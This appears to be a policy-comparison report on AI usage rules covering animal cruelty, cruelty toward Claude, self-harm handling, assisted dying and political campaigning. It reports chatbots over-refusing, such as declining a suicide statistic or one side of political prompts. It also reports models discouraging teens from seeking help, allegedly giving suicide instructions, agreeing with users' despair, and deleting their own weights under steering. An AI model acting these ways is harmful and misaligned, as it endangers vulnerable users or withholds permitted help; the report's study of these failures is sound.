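Anthropic and SpaceXSI name animal cruelty in their policies, but OpenAI doesn't. SpaceXSI lists "engaging in animal cruelty" among harmful and abusive activities, under its heading about complying with the law. Anthropic forbids promoting, trivialising or glorifying animal cruelty, and separately forbids facilitating violence against animals. Neither company gives a reason. Meta's filter includes animal abuse in its definition of violent crimes. Amazon's filter mentions only "a person, group, or thing" in its definition of violence, which covers animals only if "thing" includes them.

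Neither policy defines cruelty, and the legal and harm tests would define it very differently. Many US states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer who asks how to keep hens in cages may be doing nothing wrong under a legal test. The farmer may still be doing a great deal of harm under a test that counts animal suffering. Anthropic's ban on facilitating violence against animals is broad enough to cover hunting, although the company probably didn't intend that.

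There are two main accounts of who is wronged by cruelty to animals. Mill thought the law should protect animals for their own sake, so the animal is the victim. *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) describes the alternative view of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have moral duties only to human beings, including themselves. He still thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls compassion and makes people more likely to treat one another badly. SpaceXSI's legal heading is compatible with both accounts, since lawmakers could pass a cruelty law for either reason. Anthropic's ban on glorifying cruelty fits Kant's account somewhat better, because a story can glorify cruelty without hurting an animal. It is also compatible with Mill's if such stories encourage real abuse.

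### Cruelty toward AI models

Two entries below its ban on glorifying cruelty to animals, Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic announced the rule on 8 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company said the rule covers only "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models are exempt, so a programmer may swear at Claude over broken code and a novelist may write a scene in which someone torments a robot.

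The word "needless" makes the rule resemble laws that protect animals. In England, causing an animal unnecessary suffering is an offence, and courts consider whether the person had a legitimate purpose. No comparable law protects AI models, so Anthropic's rule goes further beyond existing law than any of the others discussed here.

Enforcement is mild, and the main sanction is that Claude ends the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to do this since August 2025. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude should do so only as a last resort or at the user's request, and never when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) points out that Anthropic has never published how often Claude ends conversations.

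Anthropic gave less explicit reasons in 2026 than it had a year earlier. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the new policy doesn't mention model welfare, the idea that AI systems might deserve some of the protection that living things receive. But when Anthropic first let Claude end conversations, it called this a low-cost precaution in case such welfare is possible. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

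SmarterArticles identifies three possible beneficiaries of the ban: the model, the abusive user, and everyone else, including people the user later meets and future models that learn from records of the abuse. Harkness extends Kant's argument to the user, whose habits might get worse even if the model feels nothing. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports another theory, that Anthropic wants better training data. That seems a weak reason for a ban, since the company could leave abusive conversations out of the data.

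The way Anthropic enforces the rule suggests that the rule is mainly meant to protect the model. Ending a conversation spares the model further abuse, if it can suffer abuse at all. It does much less for the user's character, because the user can simply open a new conversation. The exemption for dark fiction also suggests that the rule is mainly for the model, since someone worried about users' habits might also worry about cruel fantasies.

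Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, rejects the premise. "AIs are not conscious. They do not feel, experience, or suffer," he wrote in September 2026, before Anthropic announced the rule. By Goa's summary, the essay mainly argues that Anthropic's approach is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real. This is a good objection to relying on what Claude says about itself. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%, and a model trained on different documents might have given a very different figure. Training could also have produced the apparent distress. The objection is weaker against the precaution, which doesn't depend on Claude's testimony. The precaution requires only that people can't rule out suffering by other means. Suleyman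 thinks they very nearly can, because he regards consciousness as probably biological.

In September 2026, as SmarterArticles recounts, Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg published a study of 25 models whose weights are public. They found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to pain and differs from the one for fear. When they strengthened the pain pattern, the models expressed worthlessness and chose far more often to delete files, including their own weights. Strengthening the fear pattern by the same amount didn't have that effect on their choices. The results show that the models represent pain and that the representation affects what they do, but not that they feel anything, since a system could represent pain without experiencing it.

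A project called the AI Torture Chamber then used the same technique to push models into extreme states, and people who read the outputs online demanded its removal. Anthropic's rule wouldn't have applied, both because the project used models from Alibaba and other developers and because Anthropic exempts research. If models can suffer, this is a large gap in protection, though a company's usage policy can't govern other companies' models.

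Suleyman also warns that granting moral protections to increasingly capable systems would make them harder to control. Letting Claude leave an abusive conversation gives it very little power, so his warning applies more to protections that might follow than to this rule. Pope Leo XIV has likewise distinguished human minds from machines, which he said merely compile data. Anthropic takes the possibility that Claude can suffer seriously enough to restrict what paying customers may do. It doesn't assert in the rule that Claude can, so it doesn't contradict either man outright. The other three companies' policies include no similar restriction.

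## Self-harm: a rule broken or a person in distress

Rules on self-harm mainly protect the user, while most rules in a usage policy protect other people from the user. Someone who breaks a self-harm rule may therefore also be the person who most needs help. A company can refuse the request, suspend the account or offer support, and its published category often doesn't make clear which it will do.

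### Where each company puts self-harm

| Text | Place in the list | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, filter | Three labels | Promoting or depicting self-harm; a speaker's intent; instructions |
| OpenAI, policy | "Protect people" | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Microsoft, filter | Own category | Language about deliberately injuring or killing oneself; eating disorders |
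| Meta, filter | Own category | Responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm |
| Qwen, filter | Own category | Advocating or encouraging self-harm, or detailing methods |
| Google, filter | Inside dangerous content | Promoting, facilitating or giving instructions for self-harm |
| Google, policy | Dangerous or illegal activities | Facilitating self-harm |
| AWS, filter | None | No definition names it |
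| Anthropic, policy | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | Suicide, self-harm, concealment, eating disorders, body ideals |
| SpaceXSI, policy | Complying with the law; not harming people | "Critically harming" human life, "yours or anyone else's" |

Google's page for app developers names self-harm in its definition of dangerous content, next to weapons and illegal goods, but its main page on the Gemini safety settings mentions only "dangerous activities". Either way, developers can't adjust the filter for self-harm separately. The main page suggests that someone writing video game dialogue might allow more dangerous content. A studio that did this to write sword fights would also loosen its filter on content about suicide.

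Amazon's definition of misconduct includes harming "a person", which might include the user, but that is a strained reading. Developers can fill the gap with what AWS's *Create your guardrail* calls a "denied topic", a subject they describe for their application to avoid. A denied topic for suicide will also block people asking for help unless developers word it narrowly.

The word "critically" in SpaceXSI's rule suggests a threat to life, so the rule probably doesn't cover most disordered eating or injuries without suicidal intent. Anthropic's much broader rules forbid asking for methods of self-harm or ways to hide it, promoting eating disorders, and "shaming, ranking, or critiquing people's bodies based on their size or shape". Read literally, the last of these stops a bodybuilder from asking Claude to critique his physique before a competition.

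Anthropic's rules against body shaming and unhealthy dieting cover adults, while OpenAI's similar rules protect only minors. This looks like a real difference in values, since both companies think such content can hurt people.

### One label, two opposite responses

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes two goals for conversations with people at risk: to avoid facilitating harm, and to calm the situation and guide the person to support. The model should withhold a method from a user who asks for one, but it should usually keep talking with a user who says they want to die. If a filter gives both messages the same label, the developer can't tell from the label which response is appropriate.

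Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone whose friend has died by suicide and who asks for advice on coping with thoughts of self-harm. Medium severity includes wishes to die, instructions for self-harm, and bullying that encourages it. Microsoft's default setting filters medium severity and above, so an application may block someone who expresses a wish to die in the same way as it blocks a bully who encourages self-harm. A request for instructions on drastic weight loss is only low severity, so it gets through by default.

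OpenAI's separate labels for intent and instructions let a developer offer support to a user who expresses intent and block instructions. But neither definition clearly covers a user who asks about methods without explaining why, because that user hasn't expressed an intention or given instructions. OpenAI also warns that the filter can flag a refusal or another careful reply if it discusses harmful content, so a developer who blocks every flagged reply could block a supportive one.

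In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain that clinicians distinguish self-injury without suicidal intent from suicidal behaviour, though the two often occur together. Therapists may teach people who injure themselves other ways to cope with intense emotion, while for suicidal patients they may prefer a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. A helpline number alone is not a safety plan, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a number may be offering inadequate care. They add that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself harm them.

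Studies have found that models sometimes withhold too much and sometimes reveal too much. Santos and colleagues tested six models in 2025 and found that few consistently kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that an open model, OLMo 2, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk. In a study by the research organisation RAND, Gemini wouldn't even answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, while ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of different methods. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail today.

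A policy against self-harm doesn't ensure that users get support either. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Grok that ended in January 2026 and used accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm, and it sometimes discouraged testers from seeking professional help.

### How accurate OpenAI's labels are

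OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates each label by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that belong to the category, and recall is the share of messages in the category that the filter flags.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 messages contain instructions for self-harm. If a filter flags 25 messages and is right about 15 of them, its precision is 15/25 = 0.6 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. The developer can catch more by lowering the threshold, the score at which the filter flags a message. If it now flags 60 messages and is right about 18, recall rises to 0.9, but precision falls to 0.3. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The area is 1 for a perfect filter, while for one that guesses at random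 it is about the share of messages that belong to the category, which is 0.02 here.

OpenAI reports scores of 0.841 for the general self-harm label, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. Of the 13 labels, only threatening harassment scores lower than instructions. These scores are not the share of messages the filter classifies correctly. Rare categories also tend to score lower, and OpenAI doesn't report how common each category was in the test data, so the gap doesn't prove that instructions are harder to recognise than intent. OpenAI ran the test in September 2024 on text from public sources, so the scores don't measure how well the labels work on images.

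Precision may be much worse in ordinary use, where few conversations concern suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 450 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms, so its precision would be about 4%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to 22 people who don't need it for each person who does causes little harm, but mistakenly sending the police to 22 homes causes much more. Even a correct flag is a weak predictor of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

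### When someone else is hurting the child

OpenAI's intent label is unusual because it describes the condition of the person writing. In their November 2026 audit of 17 taxonomies, Egal and Taskin list it among the 15 categories that concern the user's condition or the effect on the user. They also coded where the harm in each of these categories comes from.

In ten of the 15 categories, the harm comes from the AI system, for instance when a child becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Two concern personal information that children give away, and two don't identify a source. In the last, OpenAI's intent label, the user is the source. None covers a child's disclosure of abuse by someone else. The closest by name is "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" in KORA, a child-safety benchmark, but that category covers what a model mustn't say about such homes.

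The sample combined nine deployed safety systems with eight research or child-safety frameworks. The 30 categories too vague to code came mostly from two research projects, Safe-Child-LLM and WildGuard, which named their categories without defining them.

Egal and Taskin wrote five short conversations in the voice of a child and tested six chatbots on them. They scored the 30 responses from 0, for ignoring what the child disclosed, to 3, for asking an open question that let the child decide what to tell next. No response scored 3. In one conversation, a child getting help with science homework mentions being outside until one o'clock because "mums bf was in a mood again". Five chatbots expressed sympathy and returned to the homework, while Grok only corrected the number of sentences in its answer.

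In another conversation, the child asks whether it counts if someone hits you only when drunk, then takes the question back. Three chatbots still said it mattered, and three dropped the subject. Seven responses scored 2, for recognising a safety problem and offering a resource, and six of those came from the conversation about a friend's abuse. Even in that conversation, Perplexity refused to help keep the secret but then suggested ways to hide the messages.

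Egal and Taskin call these tests "a demonstration, not a measurement". They ran each conversation once, in English, and a second run might produce different scores. They did all the coding themselves and initially disagreed on six scores, all in the conversation about the friend. That conversation had the best results, but its scores are the least certain.

The audit probably undercounts categories that describe the user. Egal and Taskin coded Microsoft's self-harm category as describing output, based on its short definition, although the category's severity levels include people seeking help. They coded a category in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset the same way, even though its definition includes "expressions of self-harm intent". Neither choice affects the finding about abuse by others, which seems sound for the 17 taxonomies.

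That finding doesn't hold for all safety software. Smoothwall, which sells monitoring software to schools, has a category that includes "disclosures or discussions of current or past abuse and neglect". Anthropic's policy has no such category, but in it the company promises to report cases where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse, and a child's message could reveal such a case.

Adding a category would raise further problems. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive filter would flag many harmless messages. Blocking a real disclosure would make things worse, and alerting a parent could alert the abuser. Egal and Taskin argue that companies should still name and measure these cases before anyone builds a detector. This seems right because a company can test how its chatbot replies without reporting any family to the authorities.

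### Recovery stories and admissions on social media

Social media platforms have had to separate promotion of self-harm from disclosure of it for much longer than AI companies have. Meta, TikTok and YouTube all forbid content that encourages suicide or explains how to do it, but allow people to describe their recovery. Their rules differ more for people who are still struggling.

Meta lets adults discuss current thoughts of self-harm, partly so that friends can respond. It puts warning screens over some images of healed scars. Since January 2024 it has not shown teenagers posts about ongoing struggles with self-harm, even when a friend wrote them. TikTok forbids sharing plans for suicide or self-harm, so users can break its rules by disclosing their own plans, even if they encourage nobody else. YouTube lets people share their own experiences but restricts details that viewers might copy.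 Since 2023, for example, it has let only adults watch some videos about recovery from eating disorders.

These rules mostly protect the audience, because vulnerable people may imitate what they see. A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so that reason for removing an admission of self-harm doesn't apply. But a chatbot, unlike a post, can answer follow-up questions and adapt instructions to one person. AI companies therefore have reason to be more permissive than platforms about admissions and at least as strict about methods.

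### Lawsuits and new laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

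Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports their allegations that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed instructions and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, while OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening. If so, OpenAI had the right category and detected the danger but failed to act on it.

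OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms, including the ban on using the service for self-harm. OpenAI was using a rule meant to protect users to defend itself against a user's parents. Whatever its legal merits, this is a poor use of the rule, since a contract is unlikely to deter someone in a suicidal crisis.

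The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards by telling its models to stay in conversations about suicide instead of refusing them. Clinicians also favour keeping the conversation open, so the instruction wasn't necessarily wrong. But continuing the conversation becomes dangerous if the model agrees with the user's despair or supplies a method. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards are harder to maintain in long conversations.

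OpenAI changed its rules for teenagers while the lawsuits were under way. The company said it was putting "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*), and it promised to try to contact parents when a minor considered suicide. *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025) links a further update that December to the wrongful-death cases. According to Fox News, the updated rules say that ChatGPT should put protection above a teenager's autonomy when safety risks appear, and take extra care with body image and eating.

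Companies have been more reluctant to involve the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. It then said that it might contact the authorities if a minor was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

Several US states passed laws about chatbots and suicide in 2025. New York's, in force since that November, requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. A filter that checks only the model's output can't satisfy this law, because the duty depends on what the user expresses. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users at risk to crisis services,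 and it lets injured users sue.

Companies can partly comply with both laws by showing a helpline message, which clinicians consider insufficient by itself. Illinois instead banned AI systems from providing therapy. In December 2025 Chinese regulators proposed that a human take over the conversation when a user raises suicide, and contact a guardian or another chosen person. This is closer to what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which one helper introduces the person directly to the next, but it would require far more staff and give the user much less privacy.

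### Assisted dying and the limits of protection

Few people object to protecting a 14-year-old from suicide, but it is harder to decide how far to protect an adult. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a balance between safety, helpfulness and "user autonomy" for adults, with extra safeguards for teenagers. Assisted dying raises the question of how far to respect an adult's autonomy, because the person wants to die and the law in some places allows doctors to help. In Oregon, for example, an adult whom doctors expect to die within six months can request a lethal prescription, and two doctors must confirm the diagnosis and the patient's capacity to decide.

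None of the four usage policies mentions assisted dying. Oregon's statute provides that a death under its rules isn't suicide, so OpenAI's ban on facilitating suicide arguably doesn't apply to a patient there. SpaceXSI's rule applies if read literally, since taking the prescribed drug ends the user's own life. Anthropic's ban on soliciting methods of suicide might apply only if "suicide" has its everyday meaning rather than its legal one.

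The best argument for protection is that suicidal crises often pass. Roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which stops people from doing what they haven't freely chosen, from hard paternalism, which overrides free choices. Soft paternalism is compatible even with Mill's harm principle. Mill thought a passer-by could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person didn't want to fall.

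Someone who puts autonomy first can accept this and still object that it justifies only a delay. Once it is clear that the person understands the choice and isn't acting on a passing impulse, soft paternalism gives no reason to interfere. Assisted dying laws that require repeated requests and medical assessments reflect this reasoning.

Defenders of protection can reply that a chatbot can't carry out those assessments. It can't verify whether the user is really ill, is under pressure from relatives or has untreated depression. Models also tend to agree with users, which is especially dangerous when a user is considering ending their life. Some disability campaigners add that presenting death as an option implies that disabled people's lives are worth less.

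These are good reasons to leave the decision and the drug to doctors, but much weaker reasons to refuse to discuss the subject. A dying patient may want to know who qualifies, how long the process takes or how to tell their children. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A chatbot that can only give a helpline number may leave these people with nobody to talk to.

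Where assisted dying is lawful, companies can respect both concerns by having their chatbots explain the law but withhold methods. Patients there get the drug and the instructions from medical staff, so they lose very little if a chatbot withholds methods. Explaining the law helps them a great deal and gives someone in a sudden crisis hardly any means to act.

The disagreement remains for an adult with a painful but non-terminal illness who lives where no such law exists. If that person has thought about the decision for years, refusing to discuss methods may override a free choice. A company could defend its refusal by saying that it can't reliably distinguish this person from someone who would be glad next month to have survived. This is a better defence than claiming that such a life is always worth continuing, which a company is badly placed to judge.

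## Political content and campaigning

Companies also disagree about how much to trust adults with political persuasion. OpenAI forbids most campaign messages, even truthful ones, while Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI object mainly to deceptive ones. Anthropic used to be about as strict as OpenAI, but it dropped its last rule aimed at honest campaigning in November 2026.

### The current rules

| Company | Political uses the policy forbids | Honest campaigning |
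|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference, discouraging people from voting | Mostly forbidden |
| Anthropic | False political information, undisclosed fakes, hidden sponsors, voter suppression, disrupting elections | Allowed |
| Google | Misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", made to deceive | Allowed |
| SpaceXSI | No apparent election clause; misleading others about the use of AI | Apparently allowed |

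OpenAI's policy bans "political campaigning" without defining it. The company's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the term to creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may draft a speech with ChatGPT, because a person will deliver it, but may not turn the same text into a campaign email. Campaign staff may also use ChatGPT for research, budgets and internal memos, but not to decide which voters should get which messages or to build a chatbot that talks to voters. The rule applies to every user, including people who don't work for a campaign.

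The page doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled", and it defines campaigning but not lobbying. If a tenants' group asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to the city council about rents, the ban on lobbying may cover the letter. Anthropic allows it as long as the group doesn't hide who is behind it.

Anthropic and Google both forbid political deception but differ on honest mistakes. Anthropic bans generating "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", whatever the user's intention. Read literally, the ban covers a candidate who unknowingly repeats a wrong crime statistic. Google's clause applies only when someone means to deceive. It is also limited to claims about processes, such as how votes are counted, so a lie about an opponent's private life would have to fall under Google's general ban on deceptive actions.

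X, the social network under the same ownership as Grok, has its own election rules for users' posts. Sifaoui (2025), in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, describes a revision that lists elections, censuses, major referendums and ballot initiatives as protected events. A false polling date written with Grok could therefore break X's rules if posted there, even though SpaceXSI's policy doesn't appear to mention elections.

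Only two of the main moderation filters have a political category. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has one for elections, which covers false information about voting, such as when, where or how to vote. Qwen's filter has one for politically sensitive topics. Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters have none, and Google has retired a "civic integrity" setting it once offered Gemini developers. None of these filters has a category for campaigning, so developers can't use OpenAI's filter to enforce the company's ban on it.

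### How Anthropic's rules changed

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy: one from September 2023, two from June 2024, one from September 2025 and the current one.

In June 2024 Anthropic forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that ruled out a pupil's persuasive essay on school uniforms. The policy also banned lobbying, including contacting officials to influence legislation. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) lists targeted campaigns and requests for votes or donations among the prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, from warnings to bans for some repeat violators. Most violations Anthropic found around the US election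 involved campaigning.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy allowed honest political advocacy. The company explained in *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had adopted its earlier broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy. Users then complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic kept a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It described the activities it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive". Targeting presumably counted as invasive, since even a truthful message can exploit information a voter never chose to share.

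By April 2026, Anthropic was checking that Claude would help political campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. Refusing to write a campaign leaflet now counted as a mistake, though the 2024 policy would have justified it. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

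The current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, drops the ban on personalised targeting. Anthropic presented this as "refocusing" its elections section, part of the refinement it makes in every version, and said that most of the policy's changes clarify existing rules, though removing a ban is more than a clarification. Other clauses still prohibit campaigns from misusing private information, inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, or aiming lies or intimidation at particular voters. A campaign that uses lawfully obtained data to send honest messages breaks none of these rules.

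*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published shortly before the change, reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations and broke the election rules in about 0.002%.

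The last figure is weak evidence that looser rules are safe. Even if all 250,000 conversations in the sample were American, 0.002% is only five conversations, so a few misclassifications could double the rate. The figures also exclude use by companies that connect their own software to Claude, which is how a firm would probably write to thousands of voters. And the rate depends on what Anthropic prohibits. Ordinary campaigning made up most violations in 2024, but by October 2026 it was no longer prohibited.

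### Qwen's political category and Chinese law

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines Qwen's category "Politically Sensitive Topics" much more narrowly than the name suggests. It covers only deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The information must also be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. Neither an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 nor harsh criticism of a president meets that definition.

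China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The measures also prohibit false and harmful information, but several of the other prohibitions can apply to true statements.

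A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an approved way rather than avoid the subject altogether.

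Qwen's definition corresponds only to the Chinese rules on false information. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found a ban on disrupting social order in DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies, which is closer to the rest of the Chinese rules. Qwen may have chosen a narrow definition because it offers the filter for download, in 119 languages, to developers who mostly don't have to follow Chinese law. Alibaba's own chatbots in China still have to meet the full requirements, so the definition is a poor guide to what those chatbots will discuss.

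The filter may also flag more than its definition covers. The Qwen team had several of its own language models label much of the training data and gave each example the category they chose most often. If those models had learned to treat any mention of Tiananmen as a political harm, the filter could have learned to do the same. Its benchmark scores don't show whether this happened, because they measure how well it separates safe from unsafe content across broad English, Chinese and multilingual datasets. A better test would give the filter true and false statements about the same events, some in China and some elsewhere. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to answer when journalists asked it about Tiananmen in January 2025, but DeepSeek is a different company, so the refusal isn't evidence about Qwen's filter.

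### Honesty, access and stability

Bans on deception protect honesty in persuasion. Voters can judge an argument properly only if they have accurate facts and know who is making it. A concern for honesty gives a company no reason to block a truthful message, however partisan.

People who care more about equal access to political speech have a reason to oppose OpenAI's ban. A candidate with no staff can use a chatbot to write leaflets in four languages, which a rich opponent could always pay someone to do. But rich campaigns can also buy more data about voters and send more messages, so cheap writing might widen the gap between candidates.

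The Chinese rules put political stability and state authority ahead of both. Anthropic also values a kind of stability, since it forbids using Claude to disrupt the counting or certification of votes. But that rule protects voters' ability to remove their government, whereas the Chinese rules shield the government even from accurate criticism.

OpenAI's ban is harder to explain by these values because it covers honest messages and applies to governing parties as well as their opponents. OpenAI says the ban gives the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests the company is being cautious and doesn't think campaigning with AI is wrong in itself.

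### A message from a city council candidate

Suppose a candidate for city council wants to write to people who live along a bus route the council may close. Each message names the recipient's street and accurately describes the candidate's plan to keep the route. It also discloses that the campaign sent it and that AI wrote it. The campaign got the addresses lawfully from the public voter roll.

| Policy or filter | Result | Reason |
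|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy | Forbidden | Individualised campaign message |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden | Promotes a candidate |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Forbidden | Personalised targeting |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | No deception or misuse of private data |
| Google, policy | Allowed | No intent to deceive |
| SpaceXSI, policy | Apparently allowed | Open about the use of AI |
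| Meta, filter | Not covered | No false information about voting |
| Qwen, filter | Not covered | No false information |

OpenAI forbids individualised campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". But a candidate could ask ChatGPT to help draft a script and then read it aloud on each doorstep, giving voters the same facts and argument. OpenAI's rule therefore restricts the scale and automation of campaigning more than its content.

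If the campaign left out the AI disclosure, SpaceXSI's transparency rule would apply. Anthropic bans automated messages to voters at scale that "conceal their artificial origin", so it would probably object too. Google would object only if the campaign falsely claimed that a human alone had written the messages.

### A full ban or a ban on deception

OpenAI's original argument for a full ban, made before the 2024 elections, was that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion". It said it wouldn't allow applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. Caution made sense at the time, because OpenAI could loosen the rule later but couldn't undo any effect its tools had on an election.

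Research since then on personalised persuasion has had mixed results. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than its untailored ones. In a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent, but not otherwise.

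The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to persuade had a much larger effect, and a conversation changed people's minds more than a written message did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

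These studies give OpenAI a reason to restrict campaign chatbots that argue with voters, especially since the most persuasive ones may get more facts wrong, but much less reason to forbid the message about the bus route. All three studies tested models that are now old, though, so knowing about the voter might help newer models more.

A full ban also spares the company from deciding which political claims are true. Anthropic has to decide this whenever it enforces its rule on false information, and its staff may have political biases. OpenAI avoids some disputes over truth by banning campaign leaflets regardless of what they claim. But it still has to decide what counts as campaigning, which can be just as controversial. For example, an advert that praises a senator's law without mentioning the election might count as implied advocacy.

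The main practical weakness of a full ban is that it is hard to enforce. Before the 2024 US election, the Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's rule with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and produced personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes. OpenAI has enforced the rule in some conspicuous cases. In 2023, as Futurism recounts, it stopped a company from promoting ChatGPT for lobbying. In January 2024 it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips and told users that it was an AI. If OpenAI mainly catches campaigns that are open about using its tools, the ban puts them at a disadvantage to campaigns that hide it.

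Bans on deception are hard to enforce too. Anthropic tested its models in conversations that simulated influence operations, such as running networks of fake personas. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time, so determined users could probably get some help by trying repeatedly. Anthropic also monitors the models once they are in use.

Free-speech advocates criticise both kinds of ban. In 2024 Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argued that AI companies' rules on misinformation and hate were too vague and broad. When they gave chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, the chatbots refused more than 40%. Some would write a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's sport but not one against it. Vague rules let a company's staff or its model favour one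 side without anyone intending it. Anthropic has since asked the think tank to help review how its models handle free expression.

Critics also point out that US law protects a lot of political speech that these policies forbid. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections because it violated the First Amendment. Companies can reply that the First Amendment restricts only governments, and that a candidate whom OpenAI turns away can still write a campaign leaflet without AI. This reply would be weaker if most people came to write with the help of two or three companies' models, because those companies' rules would then limit political speech almost as much as a law.

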